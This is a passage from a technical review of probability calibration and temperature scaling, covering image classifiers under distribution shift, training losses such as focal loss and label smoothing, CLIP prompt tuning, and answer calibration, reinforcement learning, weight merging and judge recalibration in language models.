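where $p_k(x;T)$ is the probability of class $k$ at temperature $T$ and $y$ is the true class. The loss on an unrelated picture is lowest when all the classes have the same probability, which happens as $T$ grows without limit. An unrelated picture can therefore only push the temperature up. If the network gives it equal logits, it has no effect, and if the network gives it wide logit gaps, it pushes hard. The pictures in effect measure how confident the network is when it has no basis for an answer.

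For example, suppose a three-class model always gives logits of 10, 5 and 5, in some order, and is right on 95 of 100 familiar pictures. The best temperature is 1.37, which gives a confidence of 0.95. Adding ten textures with the same logits, each counted as a third of a correct answer, lowers the best confidence to (95 + 3.33) / 110 = 0.894 and raises the temperature to 1.77. If a shift reduces accuracy to 80%, the model with the higher temperature is overconfident by 9 points instead of 15, but it is underconfident by almost 6 points on familiar data.

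Adding texture images to the calibration data still produces a single temperature, which can't adapt to individual inputs. It improves calibration under shift because shifted data usually need a higher temperature, and the textures always raise it. If a shift made the task easier, the textures would make calibration worse. Roschewitz and colleagues found that they worsened calibration on unshifted data in Living17, Entity30, RETINA, CameLyon and CXR.

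An earlier approach, which added noise to the validation images before fitting the correction, had a similar drawback. Kim and Kwon report that it left predictions on familiar data worse calibrated than they were without correction.

### Limiting the logits during training

Four common training methods restrain the logits while the network learns. Label smoothing replaces the target for each class, $y_k$, with

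$$\tilde y_k = (1-a)\,y_k + \frac{a}{C}$$

where $a$ is the smoothing strength. Entropy regularisation, which *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) calls a confidence penalty, subtracts a multiple $b$ of the prediction's entropy from the loss:

$$-\log p_y - b\,H(p)$$

Focal loss shrinks the loss on examples that the network already gets right with high probability:

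$$-(1-p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$$

Mixup's target is $m\,y^{(1)} + (1-m)\,y^{(2)}$, where $m$ is the first picture's share of the blend. *On Mixup Training* (2019) treats these targets as a form of label smoothing.

These methods affect the scale differently. The table shows how far the true class's logit must be above each of the others to minimize the loss on one training example, with ten classes and the strengths that Roschewitz and colleagues used.

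| Training loss | Best logit gap | Confidence at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No limit | Approaches 1 |
| Entropy regularisation, b = 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.9996 |
| Label smoothing, a = 0.05 | 5.3 | 0.955 |
| Both together | 4.7 | 0.921 |

With mixup, the loss on a blend of 70% dog and 30% cow is lowest when the dog logit is only 0.85 above the cow logit. Focal loss doesn't limit how large the logits can grow, but it slows their growth. With γ = 3, its gradient is 0.385 times that of cross-entropy when the true class has a probability of 0.5, and only 0.004 times when the probability is 0.9. In the one-weight example of training on separable data, the weight would reach only about 3 after 10,000 steps with focal loss, compared with 9.2 with cross-entropy.

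In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and with focal loss. With cross-entropy, the test loss rose after epoch 150, entirely because of misclassified images. The focal-loss networks had larger final-layer weights early in training, but the cross-entropy network's weights became larger between epochs 150 and 250. Stopping the cross-entropy training when validation ECE was lowest improved calibration but left the network with a significantly higher error rate.

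On data similar to the training set, restraining the logits with label smoothing can work about as well as temperature scaling. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 15.0% with ordinary training, 2.4% with label smoothing and 2.1% with temperature scaling. For another network on ImageNet, the figures were 7.1%, 3.5% and 2.2%.

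These methods can also leave a model underconfident. Mukhoti and colleagues note that focal loss isn't a proper score in general. For example, if one of two classes is correct 90% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest at a probability of 0.90, but focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at about 0.65. A temperature fitted on familiar data to correct this underconfidence is below 1, so it also raises confidence on shifted data, where the model is less accurate.

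*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this account. The table gives the ECE, in percent, for DenseNet-121 networks on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on FMoW, a set of satellite images with a natural shift between regions.

| Training method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | After temperature scaling | FMoW | After temperature scaling |
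|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.5 | 17.2 | 41.9 | 5.7 |
| Label smoothing | 16.4 | 18.4 | 33.6 | 6.9 |
| Mixup | 14.8 | 17.8 | 25.2 | 5.5 |
| Focal loss | 13.6 | 15.0 | 28.7 | 4.1 |

On the corrupted images, temperature scaling improved calibration only for the network trained with cross-entropy and worsened it for the other three. On a corrupted version of a smaller ImageNet, it raised the focal-loss network's ECE from 15.4% to 47.6%. On FMoW, it removed most of the calibration error for every training method, probably because most of the excess confidence came from training and was already visible in the data used to fit the temperature. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the training methods.

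Roschewitz and colleagues also found, on their eight tasks, that no special training loss consistently beat cross-entropy after any correction. The training loss did matter for the raw probabilities. Without correction, combining entropy regularisation with label smoothing gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and about half the ECE of cross-entropy on Living17 and Entity30. Neither was as consistent alone. In the single-example calculation, adding entropy regularisation to label smoothing only narrows the best gap from 5.3 to 4.7, so this limit on the gap can't fully explain the benefit.

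Other training methods restrain the logits through their norm, as LogitNorm does, or smooth a fine-tuned model before averaging its weights, as BANG does.

### Removing fine detail from the training pictures

Zhang and colleagues propose a method, FGR, that is meant to change which cues the network uses as well as how large its logits get. They assume that shifts mostly alter the fine detail in pictures, such as noise and texture, and that networks use this detail as a shortcut. In each epoch, they filter a random part of the training pictures, splitting each picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discarding fine detail as JPEG compression does.

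The filter alone improved calibration under some shifts but left the network underconfident on familiar pictures, with an ECE of 11.5% on CIFAR-10. FGR therefore computes two gradients at each step. One, $g_{\text{main}}$, comes from a version of focal loss on all the pictures, and the other, $g_{\text{cal}}$, comes from a smooth version of ECE on the unfiltered ones. If their dot product is negative, following the main gradient would worsen calibration on familiar data, so FGR removes the conflicting part:

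$$g = g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\lVert g_{\text{cal}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{cal}}$$

If the main gradient is (3, −1) and the calibration gradient is (0, 1), their dot product is −1, so the update uses (3, 0). A small enough step in this direction doesn't increase the calibration loss on the training images. With both parts, the ECE on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.65%, and training took 18% longer than usual.

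The gains were clearest on artificial corruptions, where FGR reduced the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 23.5% to 9.0% without lowering accuracy. On tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17, the same data as CameLyon above), FGR's ECE was 2.4%, compared with 12.2% for cross-entropy and 2.6% for mixup, a much simpler method. The paper's separate test of FGR's components reports an ECE of 1.1% for FGR on the same dataset. FGR's two results differ by more than its lead over mixup, so that lead is weak evidence that FGR is better calibrated.

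Results also varied between networks. On the same slides, FGR raised a Swin transformer's accuracy from 82.7% to 91.5% and halved its ECE. FGR also lowered a small Vision Transformer's ECE from 16.3% to 10.1%, but its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 76.0%. On Office-Home, where the test pictures have a visual style absent from training, FGR had the lowest ECE of the methods compared, but it was still 20.4%, or 13.9% after temperature scaling. No method's accuracy there was much above 34%.

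AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each picture, illustrates the risk of relying on artificial corruptions. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it had the highest accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, at 82.5%, and a low ECE of 11.0%. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, it had an accuracy of 49.1% and an ECE of 22.2%, compared with 77.5% and 15.0% for ordinary training.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) introduces a more recent training method, and its image results also come from corrupted CIFAR data. The method had lower ECE than most of the methods it was compared with at every corruption strength. Tomani and colleagues, and Kim and Kwon, also measured the gains from their per-input temperatures under artificial corruptions.

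### Pretrained models and ensembles

Starting from a pretrained foundation model improved calibration under shift more than the choice of correction did. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. Whatever the correction, these models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. Size doesn't explain the difference, because calibration tended to get worse as models trained from scratch got larger, and a fine-tuned DINOv2 was better calibrated than a network of the same design trained from scratch.

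Corrections still helped the fine-tuned models. Temperature scaling using unrelated pictures gave the best calibration, averaged over familiar and shifted data, on six of the eight tasks.

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three models, which were better calibrated under shift than their members with every correction. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data than fitting one to the ensemble afterwards. On familiar data, fitting one to the ensemble gave the lower ECE for five tasks. Averaging lowers confidence, which would explain both results.

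Calibrating with unrelated pictures often made the ensembles worse, both on shifted data (RETINA, EMBED and CameLyon) and, even more, on familiar data. Averaging already lowers confidence where the members disagree, so raising the temperature as well probably lowers it too much. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each member for ensembles, and using unrelated pictures only for single models. Their best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models.

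### Using the original model as a reference

Someone who adapts a well-calibrated foundation model can use the original to correct the adapted version. For example, test-time prompt tuning of CLIP raises confidence much more than accuracy. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, first tried keeping the tuned model's answer but reporting the original CLIP's confidence. This reduced the ECE considerably, which suggests that most of the error was inflated confidence. However, the reported confidence then came from a different probability distribution than the answer.

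Their method, CoTS, instead finds a temperature for each picture that brings the tuned model's confidence close to the original's:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_k p_k^{\text{tuned}}(x_i;\tau) - \max_k p_k^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)^2$$

The $x_i$ are altered copies of the picture, which prompt tuning already produces. CoTS uses the roughly 10% of them whose predictions have the lowest entropy, and it needs no labels or validation set. With a single copy and two classes, a logit gap of 1 in the original CLIP and 3 in the tuned model gives a temperature of 3, which lowers the tuned model's confidence from 0.953 to 0.731.

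The table gives average results, in percent, on four naturally shifted variants of ImageNet (ImageNet-A, -V2, -R and -Sketch). The range-matching row is Murugesan and colleagues' correction. O-TPT adds a penalty that pushes the captions' features apart.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 57.2 | 5.0 |
| Prompt tuning | 60.7 | 11.9 |
| Prompt tuning with range matching | 60.7 | 11.0 |
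| O-TPT | 57.5 | 5.0 |
| CoTS | 60.7 | 5.3 |
| E-CoTS | 63.0 | 5.4 |

O-TPT gets a low ECE by giving up almost all of the accuracy that tuning gained. CoTS keeps that accuracy because it only rescales the logits. E-CoTS also averages the scaled probabilities over the altered copies. This can change the prediction, and it raised accuracy further. Across 11 other comparisons, including ordinary ImageNet, CoTS reduced the average ECE from 11.3% to 4.3%, matching the original CLIP.

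CoTS had a larger advantage when the captions had first been tuned on labelled data with CoOp, which inflates confidence. In that case, CoTS reduced the ECE on the ImageNet variants from 20.0% to 5.1%, while range matching reduced it to 16.0%.

CoTS can be only about as well calibrated as its reference, the original CLIP. On ImageNet-A, the original CLIP had an ECE of 8.3% and CoTS had 7.9%. On ImageNet-R, where prompt tuning had done little harm to calibration, CoTS raised the ECE from 4.8% to 5.1%. If a shift made the original model overconfident, CoTS would be overconfident too.

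*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) replaces the entropy objective used in tuning with one based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. On a set of fine-grained classification tasks, adding a temperature alone reduced the ECE from 11.7% to 8.7%, while adding a temperature and replacing the objective reduced it to 3.6%.

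## Does the same account hold for language models?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a softmax probability, and the software samples the next token from these probabilities. Each step is therefore a classification with a very large number of classes. The same proofs apply as for other classifiers, so scaling the logits never changes which token is most probable. People choose a β when they set a chatbot's temperature.

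Most people want whole answers from a language model, though, and the account holds only partly for these because an answer can span many tokens and be worded in many ways.

### Scaling can change the most common answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. It starts its reply with "Sydney" with probability 0.4, "Canberra" with probability 0.3, and "It" with probability 0.3. Replies that start with "It" always continue as "It's Canberra". The most probable first token is "Sydney", but 60% of the sampled replies say Canberra.

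| Scale factor β | Replies saying Sydney | Replies saying Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 63% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 47% | 53% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

"Sydney" is the most probable first token in every row, but the most common answer changes at β = 2.41, where 0.4^β equals 2 × 0.3^β. This corresponds to a temperature of about 0.42, well within the range people use. The leading answer's share falls from 60% to 50% before rising, so a larger β can make a model less confident in its answer.

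When the right answer can be worded in two ways, the softmax treats each wording as a separate class, so the answer's probability is split between them. People often sample many replies from a language model and take the most frequent answer. Changing the temperature can then raise or lower accuracy, which it can't do for a classifier because the predicted class stays the same.

### A higher temperature can make text more predictable

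Software scales the logits separately at each token. Scaling the probabilities of whole texts would require a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible. If whole texts could be scaled, the classifier results would hold with each complete text as a class. Mattei and Loureiro show that these results can fail when the scaling is done token by token.

Their example is a model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second is nearly a coin flip (1 with probability 0.51). After a 0, the second is almost always 0 (probability 0.99). Working out the entropy of the two-token text gives:

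| Temperature | Probability that the first token is 1 | Entropy of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.690 | 1.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 1.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 1.053 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 1.074 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 1.194 |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy. The first token becomes slightly more uncertain, but it is also 0 more often, and what follows a 0 is almost certain. The second effect is larger.

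The dip is only about 2%, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters for real models. They do cite an experiment by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which temperature correlated only very weakly with the creativity of the text. The same toy model also shows that a very low temperature needn't produce the most probable text. At a temperature of 1, the most probable text is 0, 0, with a probability of 0.485, while 1, 1 has a probability of 0.26. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always produces 1, 1.

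### Calibrated tokens and calibrated answers

Calibration also has two meanings for a language model. A model has next-token calibration if, among the places where it gives its top token a probability of 0.4, the real text continues with that token 40% of the time. It has answer calibration if, among questions where 70% of its sampled replies give the same answer, that answer is right 70% of the time. For the capital of Australia, the model's confidence is 0.4 in the first sense and 0.6 in the second.

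Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured answer calibration in more than 650 tests. They used open models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, two on mathematics and two on facts. For each question they sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1, then used text matching or a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer. They took the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the replies as the confidence.

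Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text, were well calibrated when asked to reply with a word or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

This is surprising, since nobody trains a base model on the calibration of its answers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it follows from log loss. Suppose a model's sampled answers agree 70% of the time on some kind of question, but the common answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by $e^\tau$ and rescale. With confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the average log loss changes by

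$$\log(c\,e^{\tau} + 1 - c) - a\tau$$

whose slope at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. For 0.7 and 0.6, the best choice multiplies the wordings by 0.64 and saves 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version: answers are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. Well-trained base models should have few such easy improvements left.

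The adjustment adds the same $\tau$ to the log-probability of every wording of one answer, however probable each wording is, which a temperature fitted to tokens can't do in general.

The same reasoning explains why base language models are less overconfident than the image networks Guo and colleagues tested. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. People who train image classifiers often watch the error rate instead and keep training, as Soudry and colleagues did. Training with log loss can therefore make the logit scale grow, but base language models mostly avoid this.

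The argument covers only questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, though they didn't test this.

### Why reinforcement learning raises confidence

Developers train a base model further to make it a chatbot, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. Suppose one of two possible answers is right 60% of the time, and the model gives it with probability $p$. The average log loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$, which keeps rising until $p = 1$. Training on rewards therefore favours certainty even when the evidence doesn't justify it.

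Many of the instruction-tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated, and most of these were overconfident. Their cleanest comparison uses three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example replies with log loss, and a version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies where one is preferred. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. DPO isn't strictly reinforcement learning, and this is a single family of models, but the result suggests that the choice of loss affects calibration more than fine-tuning itself does.

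*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a choice between several equally good options and one bad one. Under two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, the model ends up always choosing the same good option. If one of these algorithms also penalises distance from the starting model, and training converges, the good options keep their original probabilities relative to one another.

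That proportion rule shows how reward training can differ from logit scaling. Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2 for two good options and 0.5 for a bad one. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the probability of each good option by the same factor, then rescales all three to sum to 1. If this factor is 54.6 (a penalty weight of 0.25), the probabilities become 0.59, 0.39 and 0.02. No positive β could produce this result, because a larger β would raise the probability of the bad option and a smaller one would only bring the three probabilities closer together. So a post-trained model can be overconfident without its logits simply being too large.

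Mattei and Loureiro write that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning damage both next-token and answer calibration, but the experiments they cite, by Nakkiran and colleagues, measured only answer calibration. For single tokens, the best evidence here comes from multiple-choice questions, where one letter can be the whole answer. Instruction-tuned models are poorly calibrated on those too, as the merging results below show.

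### Why chain-of-thought can leave a model underconfident

Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, made base models underconfident on mathematics questions. Suppose 60% of the reasoning attempts on each question reach the right answer, and the rest reach many different wrong answers. The right answer is nearly always the most common one, so accuracy is close to 100%, but confidence is only 60%. An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities is underconfident for a similar reason when its members make independent mistakes.

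The loss argument also fails here. To correct its confidence from the first token, the model would need some internal estimate of the result of a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models to immediately predict the distribution of the model's answers to a grade-school mathematics question. The model's answers were usually well calibrated when the add-on did well, but usually not when it did badly, as with chain-of-thought.

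Instruction-tuned models that used chain-of-thought were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder, competition-style ones. The models generated all of these replies at a temperature of 1, so the results describe confidence in general and don't measure how much a different logit scale would help. Lowering the temperature would probably make the attempts agree more often, but it could also change which answer is most common, as in the Sydney and Canberra example.

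### Merging a chat model with its base model

If post-training damages calibration, mixing some of the base model's weights back in might repair it. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tried this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* with Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, in effect applying WiSE-FT to language models. They mainly used spherical interpolation, which rotates from one set of weights to the other, but plain averaging gave almost the same results.

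The table gives accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. The percentage is the instruction-tuned model's share of the merge.

| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, base | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% |
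| Merged, 40% | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% |
| Merged, 90% | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 43.6% | 0.063 | 29.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 43.1% | 0.451 | 71.4% |
| Merged, 70% | 45.8% | 0.192 | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32.7% | 0.059 | 7.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 37.7% | 0.191 | 73.0% |
| Merged, 90% | 37.7% | 0.064 | 39.2% |

Merging restores only part of the base model's calibration. The 40% Gemma merge is more accurate than both its parents, and its ECE is less than half that of the instruction-tuned model, but still nine times that of the base model. It also loses almost half of the instruction-tuned model's IFEval score. For Llama, a merge with 10% of the base model removed two thirds of the calibration error but lowered the IFEval score by 34 points. Merging can also weaken the effects of safety training. With 10% of the base model, Gemma-3-12B's score on a test of avoiding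 toxic text fell from 86.4 to 58.2.

Instruction tuning hurt the Gemma models' calibration by inflating their confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, their average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%, while accuracy barely changed. An oversized logit scale would produce the same pattern, and a single temperature could bring average confidence back down to match accuracy.

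But the weight change made by instruction tuning does far more than scale the logits. When Hu and colleagues moved Gemma-3-12B's weights twice as far from the base model as instruction tuning had, MMLU-Pro accuracy fell to 11.6%, and accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.8% to 0.6%. Accuracy would have stayed the same if moving in that direction had only made the logits larger. Rescaling the finished model's logits also couldn't produce the merged models' gain in accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

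Hu and colleagues prefer merging to temperature scaling because it can raise accuracy and needs no labelled data for each task. Someone with a few labels who only wants calibrated probabilities could probably do better by fitting a temperature to the instruction-tuned model, which would also keep its ability to follow instructions.

Lin and colleagues warn that an overconfident parent dominates an average, and BANG lowers confidence before merging to prevent this. The merges also provide a limited test of that warning. The parents' confidence differed greatly, but the half-and-half Gemma-3-12B merge had an ECE of 0.265, close to the midpoint of its parents' 0.024 and 0.533, so the overconfident parent didn't dominate on this measure.

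### Averaging checkpoints of a reasoning model

Dang and colleagues studied a related problem in models that solve math questions. They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability ρ, Pass@k is $1 - (1-\rho)^k$. As they fine-tuned small Gemma and Qwen models on worked solutions, Pass@1 kept improving, but Pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell.

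For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its Pass@1 is 0.50 and its Pass@4 is 0.94. After more training, it solves one problem 95% of the time and the other 15% of the time. Pass@1 rises to 0.55, but Pass@4 falls to 0.74, because the model now repeats the same wrong answers to the second problem. Dang and colleagues express this as a bound on the average over problems:

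$$\text{Pass@}k \le 1 - \left((1-\bar\rho)^2 + \text{Var}(\rho)\right)^{k/2}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average success rate. More training raised the average, which helps, but also spread the success rates towards 0 and 1, which hurts.

One example is a linear classifier trained on separable data. As its weights grow, Pass@k falls while Pass@1 improves. The logit scale clearly contributes to the fall in Pass@k here, so a higher temperature might seem to be the remedy for language models too.

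Raising the temperature improved Pass@k but lowered average accuracy, because it also made the model more likely to make a mistake at every step of its reasoning. Averaging the latest weights equally with weights from early in fine-tuning improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k. No temperature tested, from 0.7 to 1.6, raised the final model's Pass@k to that of the averaged model. With many attempts sampled and one chosen for each of 500 mathematics problems, the averaged model did 5–7% better than the final model.

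This is fairly good evidence that the loss of variety wasn't only due to the scale of the logits. If it had been, changing the temperature would have recovered more of it. Dang and colleagues measured variety and accuracy but not calibration, so the averaged model may or may not be better calibrated.

### Moving a recalibrated judge to a new task

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted to a judge (a language model that grades answers) on one task still works on another. They tested 1,176 such transfers, using 13 judges and eight tasks that included arithmetic, coding and summarisation.

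Each judge wrote down its estimated probability that an answer was correct. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of this probability by T, so with T = 3 a stated 0.95 becomes 0.73. The arithmetic is the same as for logits, but it is applied to the probabilities the judge writes rather than to its internal logits, so these findings are about confidence in general.

The table covers the main 448 moves. Platt scaling is like temperature scaling but also adds a constant to the log-odds. A move is harmful if the correction gives a worse Brier score on the new task than no correction.

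| Correction | Change in Brier score | Share of harmful moves |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature from all other tasks together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature from 16 labels on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

The temperature carried over quite well, probably because the judges were overconfident on most tasks. Platt scaling did worse, likely because its constant partly reflects how often answers were correct on the old task, and that rate varies between tasks. For four larger judges, whose original probabilities were better, Platt scaling fitted on the old task made the average Brier score worse, and 55% of the transfers were harmful.

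Each task had only 40 questions, 24 to fit a correction and 16 set aside, so the individual results are noisy. A few labels from the new task still gave an advantage when Afrin and Shihab repeated the test with answers from another model, where only 5% of the moves were harmful.

They also tested whether a change in the share of correct answers could warn that a correction will fail. The correlation was 0.25 in the main test and 0.09 in the repeat, and neither could be distinguished from zero. The signal is weak because the share can stay the same while the stated probabilities become wrong. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and these probabilities are exactly right on the old task. If the new task reverses them, so that answers rated 0.25 are right 75% of the time, half of all answers are still correct, but every stated probability is off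 by 0.5. As with the reversed cue, no positive temperature can fix this.

Better probabilities didn't always lead to better decisions. Afrin and Shihab had a system accept an answer when the judge's probability was at least 0.5 and gave it a fixed penalty for not accepting. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. Temperature scaling couldn't have changed which answers were accepted, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves a probability across 0.5.
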